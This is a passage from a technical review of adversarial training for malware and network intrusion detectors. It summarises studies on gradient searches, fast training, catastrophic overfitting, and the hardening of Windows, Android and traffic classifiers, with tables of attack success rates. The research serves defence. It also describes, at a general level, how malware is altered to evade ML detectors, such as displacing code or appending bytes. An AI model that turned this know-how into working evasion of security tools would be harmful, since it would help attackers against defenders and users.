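Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for handwritten digits and seven for CIFAR-10, starting from a random point each time. They saw no benefit in using several starting points per batch, because each image gets a new one the next time it comes up.

How robust a network appears depends heavily on the search used to test it. The digit network was 89.3% accurate under 100 steps of PGD from 20 starting points, 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point, and 95.6% under FGSM. The choice of search matters just as much in training. When the limit on perturbation size was large, networks trained against FGSM learned to resist the narrow range of examples it produces but had no robustness against PGD.

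### Searching over binary features

Gradient methods change inputs by small amounts, but a program either has a feature or lacks it. The simplest remedy is to round the result of a gradient step, as in the version of FGSM that Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) describe in *PAD*. But with ordinary rounding, a step below 0.5 changes nothing, and a larger one adds every absent feature whose gradient is positive, possibly thousands at once.

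Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed four multi-step searches in 2018, each with 50 steps:

- dFGSM lets feature values take fractions between 0 and 1, moves each by 0.02 per step, and finally rounds them all at one fixed cut-off.
- rFGSM does the same but draws a random cut-off for each feature.
- Bit gradient ascent (BGA) adds, at each step, every feature whose gradient is at least the length of the whole gradient vector divided by √m, where m is the number of features.
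- Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) adds one feature per step, the one with the largest gradient.

All four keep the program's existing features and use the original program if no altered version has a higher loss.

The four-feature detector shows how much the rule matters. Its gradient is proportional to its weights, so BGA's cut-off corresponds to a weight of √11.25 / 2, or about 1.68. The fourth feature, with a weight of size 2, passes the cut-off, but the third, at 1.5, does not. The gradient's proportions stay the same at every step, so BGA never gets past a loss of 0.47. Adding the absent feature with the largest gradient at each step finds the worst case in two steps.

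That advantage did not carry over to a real network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues represented each Windows program by which of 22,761 system calls it uses. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units in six ways: ordinary training, training with each of their own four searches, and training with a 2017 method by Grosse and colleagues, which raises the network's "benign" output instead of the loss. The table gives the share of 3,800 malicious test programs that each model classified as benign, including those it missed even without an attack.

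| Search used in training | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| dFGSM | 6.4% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| rFGSM | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| BGA | 7.6% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
| BCA | 7.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Grosse | 14.0% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

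Every model did well against the search it had trained on. A defender who tested the BCA model only with BCA would have thought it excellent, but it was almost useless against most of the other searches. BCA can add at most 50 features, and it was the weakest attack on the ordinary model.

Training with rFGSM gave the best protection, although 35% of the malware still evaded detection under Grosse's attack. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this protection to the method's randomness. The rFGSM model was trained on about four times as many distinct malware vectors as the ordinary model, while the BCA model was trained on no more than the ordinary one. Variety probably helps, but even a fourfold increase covers only a tiny share of the possible versions. The rFGSM model also had a higher false positive rate, 11.8% compared with 8.2%.

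These results are now mainly of historical interest. The attacks changed feature vectors rather than working programs, and used the same 50-step searches as the training. Researchers have since broken models of this kind with stronger searches.

Researchers have also built stronger searches into training. Li and Li ran four gradient searches on each malicious app, with different distance measures and step rules, and trained on whichever result had the highest loss. They also let the searches combine every kind of edit. Allowing more edits can't lower the maximum loss an exact search finds, though it could lower the maximum an approximate search finds. Li and Li report that their approximate searches behaved as the theory predicts.

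Galovic and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by training a second network to convert file names into vectors of continuous numbers and back. PGD could then search among the vectors. The conversion is imperfect, so a vector that fools the classifier may turn into a file name that doesn't. They therefore converted the vector back after every step and counted only file names that the classifier got wrong. With the mildest settings reported, a search using FGSM fooled the classifier 56% of the time and changed about 12% of the characters. The most successful PGD search fooled it 87% of the time but changed 37% of the characters.

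None of these searches is guaranteed to get close to the maximum. Li and colleagues tried to provide such a guarantee by adding a second model that flags inputs unlike the training data, so that an attacker has to fool both models. If the detector is smooth enough, this can give the search problem a single peak that gradient steps will reach, but ordinary networks lack that smoothness.

### When no search is needed

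The defender can find the worst alteration exactly, with no extra computation, if attackers can only add features and the model is built so that no added feature can lower its score. The attacker's best choice is then to change nothing, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. Incer and colleagues proposed such monotonic classifiers for malware in 2018. A linear detector meets the condition on the model if it has no negative weights.

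The drawback is that the detector can no longer count any feature as evidence that a program is benign. If it flags some malware, it must also flag every program that has the same features plus others, however ordinary the others are. In the four-feature example, a benign program with the first, third and fourth features scores −2. Setting the two negative weights to zero raises its score to 1.5, which causes a false alarm. Raising the threshold to let it through would also let through any malware that has only the first feature. Li and colleagues write that monotonic classifiers tend to lose notable detection accuracy, but they give no figure.

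The protection also disappears if attackers can remove or hide features. Li and Li list several ways to do this in Android apps without changing what the app does. An attacker can rename components, encrypt text and decrypt it when the app runs, or call a system function indirectly so that its name never appears in the code. A detector can be monotonic in the other direction, so that removing features never lowers the score, but then adding features can lower it. No useful detector can rule out both. An attacker who can add and remove features at will can turn any list of features into any other, so a detector that ruled out both would have to give every program the same score.

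Monotonic classifiers are therefore a reasonable choice only where hiding a feature is really difficult. Elsewhere, the defender has to pay for a search.

### The cost of K steps

An ordinary training step runs the model forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient. Each step of a gradient search also needs one forward and one backward pass. Min-max training with K search steps per weight update therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is a factor of 2 for FGSM, 8 for the seven-step search on CIFAR-10, and 41 for the 40-step search on digits.

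Adversarial training takes less computation when the search covers only malware. If half of each batch is malicious, a search of K steps multiplies the computation of ordinary training by K/2 + 1 instead of K + 1. For the 50 steps used by Al-Dujaili and colleagues, the factor is 26 instead of 51. Combining searches takes more computation because their steps add up. Li and Li combine four searches, which together take 350 steps for each malicious app before each weight update.

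The rule is approximate. A search step takes slightly less computation than a training step because it doesn't need the gradient for the weights, and loading data and checking progress take the same time whatever K is. The rule also applies only to searches that follow gradients in feature space. AIMED instead edits real Windows files, and took Dyrmishi and colleagues 45.3 seconds per example. At that rate, one pass over 100,000 malicious files would take about 52 days on a single machine. Min-max training makes many passes, and the examples from one pass are out of date by the next. Measured training times for malware detectors are shorter than these figures suggest, mostly because the models are small.

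### Free and fast training

Image researchers have worked hard to avoid the factor of K + 1. "Free" training uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. It trains on each batch several times in a row, updating the weights and the alteration together each time, and makes fewer passes through the dataset to compensate. "Fast" training keeps the ordinary schedule but searches with a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

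Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared about 20 such methods using the same networks and settings, with three runs of each. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The ± figures are standard deviations across the runs. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Method | Training time, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-100 |
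|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 7,027 s | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 26.9% ± 0.2 |
| Plain FGSM | 1,996 s | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 16.6% ± 0.5 |
| Free | 1,979 s | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 21.8% ± 0.3 |
| FGSM with random start | 1,902 s | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 24.9% ± 0.5 |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 25.4% ± 0.1 |
| ELLE | 2,943 s | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 21.2% ± 2.4 |
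| NuAT | 2,937 s | 50.1% ± 0.2 | 14.4% ± 3.3 |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 26.6% ± 0.1 |

The best shortcuts nearly match multi-step training in well under half the time, but some are unreliable. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 varied enormously from run to run, and NuAT was one of the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the table on CIFAR-100.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The main cause of this unreliability is catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, a network suddenly loses robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the single-step attack it trains on. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded robust accuracy falling from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive passes over the data. The low scores in the table understate the problem because Pan and Yao kept the most robust version of each network from any point in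 training, which can predate a collapse.

The collapse is not visible in the training loss. Pan saved the network every 100 batches and found that, as robustness to ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the single-step attack had roughly matched that of PGD but became unrelated to it, so in effect the network was training on harmless alterations. Even a three-step attack gave misleading results, with measured accuracy rising to 86% during the collapse. A defender therefore has to monitor training with a considerably stronger search than the one used for training.

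Researchers have proposed remedies since 2020. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, recount that a random starting point seemed to be enough until others found that networks still collapsed when larger changes were allowed. GradAlign, proposed next, penalises networks whose gradients differ between neighbouring points, but the table shows that it gives up most of the time saved. De Jorge and colleagues' own method, N-FGSM, uses stronger random noise and takes almost no extra time. *SORA* (2026) groups the many later remedies into families, including random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and added penalties. It also notes that the collapse is more common in single-step training, which means that multi-step training is not immune.

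There is still no agreed explanation for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training (2025)* attributes it to the network forgetting features that several classes share. It is unclear what that would mean for a detector with only two classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training (2026)* compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. In this comparison, the training attack is the trigger.

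Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that destroy robustness but barely affect the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. A running average of the weights drifts much more slowly. Pan therefore measures robustness to ten-step PGD after every pass and resets the weights to their average if robustness has dropped more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of four collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the safeguard was 50.45%, about the same as with multi-step training, and training took about one hour instead of two.

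This is probably the best result so far, but it isn't conclusive. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, raising it from eight points to ten left the network with 7.9% accuracy instead of 50.6%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts as well. In one run without the safeguard, robustness collapsed on the test images but stayed high on the images used for monitoring, so the check would have missed the collapse.

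All of this evidence comes from small images with small allowed changes. Malware authors can make large changes, and the random start failed when large changes were allowed. A single gradient step also works badly on binary features. The BCA-trained detector resisted the search used to train it but few others. Collapsed image networks have the same symptom, though the cause may be different. A defender training a detector that small probably has enough compute for a multi-step search and has little to gain from the shortcuts.

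## Tests of min-max training on malware classifiers

A search over feature vectors can produce an adversarial example in a few thousandths of a second, but a search that edits a real program and keeps it working can take more than an hour. For years this slowness made min-max training with realisable examples impractical. Two large studies have since tried it, one on Windows programs and one on Android apps. In both, training a neural network on an attack made it much more resistant to that attack. Their results differ on whether the protection extends to other attacks and on how much ordinary malware the hardened detector misses.

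### Hardening a detector that reads raw bytes

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) uses MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a program byte by byte, without features designed by experts. MalConv first turns each byte into eight numbers. The loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a step along it usually produces values that don't correspond to any byte.

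They used three attacks that keep the program's behaviour the same:

- **Replacement** swaps instructions for equivalent ones or changes their order.
- **Displacement** moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- **Appending** adds bytes to the end of the file, where they never run.

In all three cases the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Displacement and appending may enlarge the file by up to 1%, 3% or 5%.

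Lucas and colleagues used 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared on VirusTotal in 2020, about half of them malicious. They labelled a program malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and left out everything in between. A deployed detector has to classify those doubtful cases too, so detection rates in the study are probably higher than they would be in use.

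Replacement and displacement work only on programs that a disassembler can read, so packed programs, which stay compressed or encrypted until they run, were not eligible. That left 126,009 programs, compared with 200 in the group's earlier work. More than a quarter of the test files were packed, and the study has no robustness figures for them.

Lucas and colleagues started with an already trained MalConv model and trained it further on batches of four unaltered programs and four adversarial examples. They altered both malware and benign programs to make the adversarial examples, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only malware.

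The main obstacle was the time needed to generate adversarial examples. In earlier work, a replacement attack took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. One pass through the training data required 55,000 batches with four adversarial examples each, so generating them at that speed would take about 31 years.

Three changes made the training feasible. The earlier attacks swept through a program up to 200 times looking for useful edits. Most of the benefit came from the first few sweeps, so Lucas and colleagues stopped after one, three, five or ten. They also removed unnecessary computation and fixed rare cases that had taken days. These fixes cut a five-sweep replacement attack from 2,116 seconds to 132 and a five-sweep displacement attack from 233 seconds to 63. Finally, they ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. An epoch, or one pass through the training data, then took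 one to ten days.

Each parallel worker fetched the latest model before starting an attack, so the examples stayed close to the current model's weak points, as min-max training requires.

### How well a shortened search protects

To test the hardened models, Lucas and colleagues attacked 100 malicious programs that the original model had detected with high confidence. They allowed up to 200 sweeps per attack and repeated the attacks five times. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold at which 0.1% of benign files raise an alarm.

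The best model trained on displacement cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. The rate fell from 26% to 6% for replacement and from 84% to 30% for appending. These are large improvements, but the test set had 100 programs, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models is only a few files.

Most of the robustness gained in training came from using the model's gradient to choose the edits. When Lucas and colleagues trained on random displacement edits, the displacement attack still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 13% after training on gradient-guided edits. Training on randomly appended bytes lowered the success rate of the appending attack only from 84% to 79%. For these two attacks, guided examples took at most 20% longer to make, so using random edits saved little time.

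A weak search still provided much of the protection. Training on one sweep of displacement cut the attack's success rate to 30%, and training on ten cut it to 9%. One sweep took 28 seconds on average, and ten took 101 seconds. As the model improved, attacks during training nearly always used every sweep allowed, so training slowed down.

Short training runs also gave most of the protection, but they lowered detection of ordinary malware. The attack succeeded 21% of the time after 10,000 batches of training on displacement, and 14% after 55,000. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rate on ordinary malware was 96.1% before hardening, 89.8% after 10,000 batches and 94.8% after 55,000. The main effect of the later training was therefore to recover ordinary detection.

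Training on small edits also protected against larger ones. Models trained on displacement that enlarged files by at most 1% let the attack succeed 20% of the time across all three size limits, compared with 16% for models trained on all three limits. For appending, training with the larger limits badly weakened detection. A model trained on all three limits caught only 17% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Displacement, appending and replacement each succeeded 94% of the time against it, although replacement had succeeded only 26% of the time against the original model. These rates cover all 100 test files, so they must include many that this model would have missed without any attack.

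### Protection against attacks left out of training

A defender rarely knows which attack will come. A year later, the same team published a full set of cross-tests in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024). For each hardened model, the paper used the most robust version, judged by the most successful attack against it. The table gives attack success rates when displacement and appending may enlarge the file by 5%. Processor time is the total across all parallel workers.

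| Examples used in training | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | True positive rate at 0.1% | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Displacement | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appending | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| Scattered bytes | 30% | 79% | 70% | 76% | 2 days |
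| Blocks of bytes | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

Training on replacement took the most computation and gave almost no protection against the other two attacks. Training on displacement protected better against the attacks it did not cover. Lucas and colleagues suggest that this may be because displacement moves and rewrites code much as replacement does, and adds bytes chosen to mislead the model, as appending does.

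An attacker who knows the model will pick whichever attack works best. Appending works best against both models, with a success rate of 33% against the model trained on all three attacks and 71% against the model trained on displacement alone. Training on a mixture therefore gave much better protection overall, even though displacement training was better against displacement. After a full epoch, the mixed model's true positive rate was 91.2%, about five percentage points below the original model's.

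Lucas and colleagues also tested the mixed model against changes that none of the three attacks makes, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. Its robust accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original model, so some protection carried over, but about half of the attacked files still evaded detection. Five of the seven changes sometimes broke the program, so real attackers would succeed somewhat less often.

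The last two rows of the table come from examples that don't work as programs. "Scattered bytes" means the search changed the most influential bytes wherever they were in the file. These examples took little time to make, but training on them gave weak protection and lowered ordinary detection badly. The 76% partly reflects how Lucas and colleagues chose the model, because a later version trained on scattered bytes for a full epoch recovered to 86%.

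In 2024 they improved this method by grouping the changed bytes into one to five blocks, which resemble the stretches added by displacement and appending more closely. They also altered one program in each batch of eight instead of four, trained for up to three epochs, and used dropout. Dropout randomly ignores parts of the input or network to keep the model from relying on a few bytes. The best model had a robust accuracy of 83% against its strongest attack, compared with 67% for the mixed model, and it caught as much ordinary malware as the original.

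This is a strong result for unrealisable examples, but it probably overstates the advantage, because Lucas and colleagues picked the best of 375 models using the same 100 programs on which they report its score. The 11 days of processor time cover only one model and exclude the search for good settings. Attacking all 375 models took several months.

To shorten that step, the team trained a simple predictor on quick measurements, such as how often appending succeeded and how smoothly the model responded to changes in nearby bytes. In one test, its predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with measured robust accuracy. When the team attacked the models in the predicted order, they found the best one after testing less than a tenth of the remaining pool.

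Results on a second network, AvastNet, support the ranking of the methods. AvastNet reads only 512 kilobytes, so appended bytes make up a larger share of its input. Training on displacement attacks lowered their success rate from 98% to 12%, but appending attacks still succeeded 99% of the time. After block training, no attack in the published table succeeded more than 12% of the time, although the accompanying text gives a robust accuracy of 71%, which is lower than the table implies.

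### A thousand Android models

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out which choices in min-max training matter. They used two datasets, one with about 150,000 apps and the other with about 323,000. They also used two lists of features, which record whether an app has certain permissions, function calls and other properties. One list keeps the 10,000 most distinctive of 1.5 million features, and the other has 379. Each detector was a neural network, a linear classifier or a decision tree five levels deep.

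The perturbation set allowed a fixed number of feature changes, from 5 to 100. Bostani and colleagues used four attacks to find adversarial examples during training. PGD and JSMA both follow gradients in feature space without checking whether an app could have the resulting features. The model misclassifies JSMA's examples with less confidence. PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid make only changes that a working app could contain. PK-Greedy requires full knowledge of the model, whereas EvadeDroid uses only its verdicts. The researchers then ran these two realistic attacks against the hardened models, using 1,000 malicious apps that the models had detected.

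PGD and JSMA took between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds per example, while the realistic attacks took more than 200 seconds. Precomputing how each possible edit changes the features cut that to about one second. Even so, training a network on PK-Greedy took around 15 hours per epoch. At one second per example, an attack could process 54,000 examples in 15 hours, more than three times the number of malicious apps in the dataset, so the one-second figure can't account for all of the training time.

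Training a single model took between 4 and 140 hours, and the whole project took more than six months on a server with a high-end graphics processor. Trying every combination of settings would have required almost 27,000 models and taken more than a decade at the same pace. Bostani and colleagues therefore changed only one or two settings at a time.

They measured ordinary detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 scores on the smaller dataset after training with three of the searches.

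| Model and number of features | No hardening | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 10,000 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| Linear, 10,000 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree, 10,000 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Neural network, 379 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Linear, 379 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, 379 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

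The neural network's results barely changed, whichever search was used in training. The linear model lost up to 19.5 points with the unrealistic searches but almost nothing with PK-Greedy. A linear model separates malware from benign apps with a single straight boundary, so moving it to catch impossible examples also pushes it through regions where real apps lie, whereas a network can bend its boundary around those regions.

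Training on worse cases did not reliably make the models more robust. JSMA-trained models resisted realistic attacks better than PGD-trained ones in 120 of 240 comparisons. One possible reason is that no real app can match the worst cases PGD finds. Letting PGD change 100 to 800 features instead brought little or no benefit and sometimes made the models less robust.

Small changes in the settings sometimes had large effects. A decision tree trained with PGD on 379 features had a robust accuracy of 58.1% against PK-Greedy when the limit was 50 changes. Its accuracy was 18.8% at a limit of 55 and 49.2% at 60. Over the same range, the neural network stayed between 55.7% and 58.6%, and the linear model between 74.6% and 77.6%.

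Bostani and colleagues checked whether the tree's decision boundary had become more jagged and found almost no change. They trained each model once with a fixed random seed, so the 18.8% may be an unlucky result for one tree. A defender who deploys one tree can be just as unlucky, and so has good reason to test the finished model instead of relying on results from similar settings.

### Transfer between realistic attacks on Android

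In Bostani and colleagues' most striking result, the neural network with 10,000 features had a robust accuracy of 63.6% against PK-Greedy after training on PK-Greedy, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training it on JSMA, which ignores what real apps can contain, gave 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. They describe these figures as accuracy gained from training, so training on PK-Greedy added almost no accuracy against EvadeDroid.

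Tong and colleagues' PDF detectors had a similar weakness after training on a single realistic attack. PK-Greedy repeatedly picks the edits that most influence the model, so training on it exposes the model to changes in the features those edits affect. JSMA can change any feature, so training on it can expose the model to changes in some of the features that EvadeDroid uses.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *REPLICANT* with newer data (224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024) and seven kinds of detector. They compared two attacks that insert the same pieces of code from benign apps but choose them differently. One is a greedy attack from Pierazzi and colleagues, whose work is also the source of PK-Greedy. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, which pieces to add next. McFadden and colleagues hardened each detector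 over 15 rounds of attack and retraining.

Against detectors trained on the greedy attack, the greedy attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time on average and the learned attack 62.4%. Against detectors trained on the learned attack, the rates were 16.3% for the greedy attack and 9.9% for the learned one. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. The greedy attack always makes the same choices for a given app and model, whereas the learned attack tries many versions while it trains, and the researchers kept every version that evaded the detector. The number of examples may also have mattered.

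The averages combine very different results from individual models. Training the linear classifier on the greedy attack did not help, and that attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Training it on the learned attack cut the success rates of both attacks to about 10%. Either kind of training helped a neural network, and training it on the greedy attack cut the learned attack's success rate to 12.1%.

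That last figure looks very different from the 0.3% robust accuracy that Bostani and colleagues found after similar training, probably because McFadden and colleagues gave both attacks the same pieces of code, while PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid can make different edits. A network can apparently learn to resist a set of edits even when another attack combines them in a new way.

A further test supports this explanation. McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the code pieces and then gave the attacker more. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the half used in training and 91.3% of the time when it could use all the pieces. Detectors trained on the greedy attack did worse at every stage, with attack success rates of 49.5% at the start and 96.1% at the end.

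These success rates come from malware that all seven detectors caught before any attack, which is probably easier to recognise than most. Hardening also made ordinary detection worse. The average F1 score in the first month of testing fell from 80.4% to 74.8% after training on the learned attack and to 77.3% after training on the greedy one. The neural network again lost nothing, while the score of a linear model designed to resist evasion fell from 78.7% to 60.8%.

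### Training within a monthly update

The training times given so far come from large research projects. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports training times for a smaller Windows detector that is updated every month with new malware. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Each update uses a fixed set of programs from spring 2024 or earlier and 500 newly labelled ones, and the updated detector is tested on the following month's malware.

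An ordinary update took 0.24 hours on one graphics card. Adding a five-step PGD search to all the training data raised this to 0.90 hours, an increase by a factor of 3.8 rather than the factor of about 6 expected from the K + 1 rule.

Li and colleagues also trained on MalGuise, an attack that changes how a program's code jumps from place to place without changing what the program does. They used one-shot adversarial retraining, running the attack once against the finished detector and then continuing to train it on the results. The update took 0.76 hours when they attacked only the new month's malware and 18.4 hours when they also attacked the older malware. Nearly all of the 18.4 hours was spent generating adversarial examples, even with 30 attacks running in parallel.

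Training on new malware alone cut the MalGuise attack's success rate from 13% to 5% and lowered the true positive rate by at most four percentage points. Including older malware cut the attack's success rate to 3% but lowered the true positive rate by 32 to 44 points. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* likewise reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial programs to the training data reduced evasion on both its datasets. One-shot retraining can therefore help against a known attack.

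Training on either PGD or MalGuise did not reliably protect models against the other attack. Training on PGD cut PGD's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%, but at false positive rates of 1% and 2%, almost none of these models resisted MalGuise better than the original model did. PGD still succeeded every time against models trained on MalGuise. Only the failure against MalGuise matters directly in practice, because PGD's examples are not realisable. A small benefit from PGD training would have been hard to see, since MalGuise succeeded only 13% of the time against the original model and each monthly test used between 54 and 541 files.

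### What explains the disagreements

Bostani and colleagues present several of their findings as contradicting those of Lucas and colleagues, including on whether training on unrealisable examples harms ordinary detection. Lucas and colleagues found that training on scattered byte changes reduced MalConv's true positive rate from 96% to 86%, whereas Bostani and colleagues found that training on PGD and JSMA examples left the Android network's F1 score almost unchanged.

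The choice of measure may explain some of this. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious apps and 9,000 benign ones. A detector that catches 850 of the malicious apps and raises 90 false alarms has an F1 score of about 88%, close to the Android network's. Its false positive rate is 1%, ten times the rate that Lucas and colleagues allowed. Hardening could reduce detection at a 0.1% false positive rate without changing the F1 score much, and Bostani and colleagues don't report detection at that rate.

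The amount of altered data and the way the changes are grouped also matter. Block training used unrealisable examples on the same Windows data and the same kind of network, yet kept the true positive rate at 96%. It altered fewer programs per batch, trained for longer and grouped the changes differently, any of which could have helped. Training on unrealisable examples does not always harm ordinary detection, on Windows or on Android.

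Studies have reached different but compatible results on whether more adversarial examples help. Lucas and colleagues kept the share of altered programs at half and varied the length of training. They found that most of the protection came early, though longer training still cut the success rate of displacement attacks from 21% to 14%. Bostani and colleagues found that altering a larger share of the malware often made neural networks more robust.

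The two teams also measured the size of an attack differently. Lucas and colleagues found that training on small displacement edits protected against bigger ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, PGD succeeded 70% of the time against the best PGD-trained model, at a false positive rate of 2%, when the attacker's limit per pixel was four times the limit in training. Training at the larger limit reduced this to 9%. Protection against larger attacks may depend on how they are larger, because a bigger displacement attack adds more bytes of a kind used in training, while a bigger pixel limit allows changes larger than any in training.

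The effect of the number of features is clearer, because Bostani and colleagues varied it while keeping the apps and model type the same. A linear classifier trained on EvadeDroid with 379 features had a robust accuracy of 31.7% against PK-Greedy, compared with 0.5% with 10,000 features. Neural networks trained on EvadeDroid with 379 features also resisted both realistic attacks well. With fewer features, there are fewer combinations for the search to miss.

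With a shorter feature list, the detector also misses some of the attacker's edits. Of the code pieces that McFadden and colleagues collected, 3,143 changed at least one of the 10,000 features, but only 1,739 changed any of the 379 features on the short list. This gave little protection without hardening. In their black-box tests, the learned attack evaded unhardened detectors with 379 features 92.5% of the time after training against a similar model.

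The choice of model can matter as much as hardening. Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against MalConv as a check, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 13% against their own unhardened image-based detector. They think a network trained on photographs responds mainly to broad patterns and largely ignores small, local changes. Their detector still failed completely against PGD, so another realistic attack might do much better than MalGuise.

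The operating system is a weaker explanation. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained a Windows detector once on unrealisable examples, which barely helped, but block training, which keeps searching for new weak points, later worked well on Windows. None of these studies ran the same attack against the same kind of detector on both Windows and Android, so the effect of the platform is unknown.

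## Tests of min-max training on network intrusion detectors

Researchers report large gains from min-max training on intrusion detectors, but the evidence is weaker than for malware. Most alter feature vectors without building traffic that has those features, and they use small networks and traffic recorded in laboratories. The most careful study builds valid traffic, but none of its three tasks is intrusion detection.

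### The first tests, on laboratory traffic

In *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization*, AbouKhamis, Shafiq and Matrawy (2019) of Carleton University in Canada applied the min-max method from malware detection to intrusion detection. They used 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15, a dataset that a commercial traffic generator produced in a laboratory. Just over half of the records are attacks. For the inner search, they adapted the four 50-step methods that Al-Dujaili and colleagues had designed for binary features to work with continuous ones. They altered only the malicious records and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model.

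They built two kinds of detector. One read 28 features of each flow, and the other read 16 principal components (weighted combinations of the original features) that together keep 95% of the variation in the data. The table gives each model's false positive rate and its range of attack success rates across the four attacks.

| Search used in training | False positives, 28 features | Attack success, 28 features | False positives, 16 components | Attack success, 16 components |
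|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 64.4–100% | 7.2% | 98.0–100% |
| dFGSM | 6.6% | 15.7–23.0% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| rFGSM | 5.4% | 19.1–28.6% | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| BGA | 3.7% | 21.3–22.6% | 10.4% | 2.9–3.0% |
| BCA | 3.9% | 18.9–24.2% | 8.1% | 4.6–5.0% |

Training on one search also protected against the other three, which it often failed to do in Al-Dujaili and colleagues' malware tests, especially when the training used BCA. BCA changes one feature per step, so 50 steps can reach all 28 features here but only a tiny fraction of the 22,761 in the malware study, which probably explains much of the difference.

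The success rates include attacks that the detectors would have missed without any evasion. The ordinary model with 28 features missed 18.4% of unmodified attacks, about as many as the hardened models missed under evasion. The ordinary model with 16 components missed 5.9%, more than any hardened version missed under evasion. The four searches therefore barely raised the hardened models' miss rates.

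Either those models were very robust or the searches had stopped working. The results for 16 components suggest the second explanation, because four searches with different rules had almost identical success rates against each model. In Al-Dujaili and colleagues' version, a search that finds nothing better returns the original input, so four failed searches would produce matching rates. AbouKhamis and colleagues interpret the matching rates as a sign that each model was equally robust to every attack. They did not run a stronger search, which could have shown which explanation was correct.

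They credit the principal components with the improvement between the two detectors. But the second detector also had different layer sizes, a lower learning rate, smaller batches and 50% more passes through the data, so the cause is uncertain. The attacks on the second detector are also hard to translate into traffic. Each component mixes many features, so moving one component changes many properties of a flow, possibly into a combination no real flow could have.

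All the false positive rates are far above the 0.1% often used in security research.

### More networks and more attacks

Abou Khamis and Matrawy (2020), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Training on Different Types of Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with feed-forward, convolutional and recurrent networks. They added a second dataset, NSL-KDD, and used five attacks from image research: FGSM, PGD, BIM (a close relative of PGD), and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which both look for very small changes.

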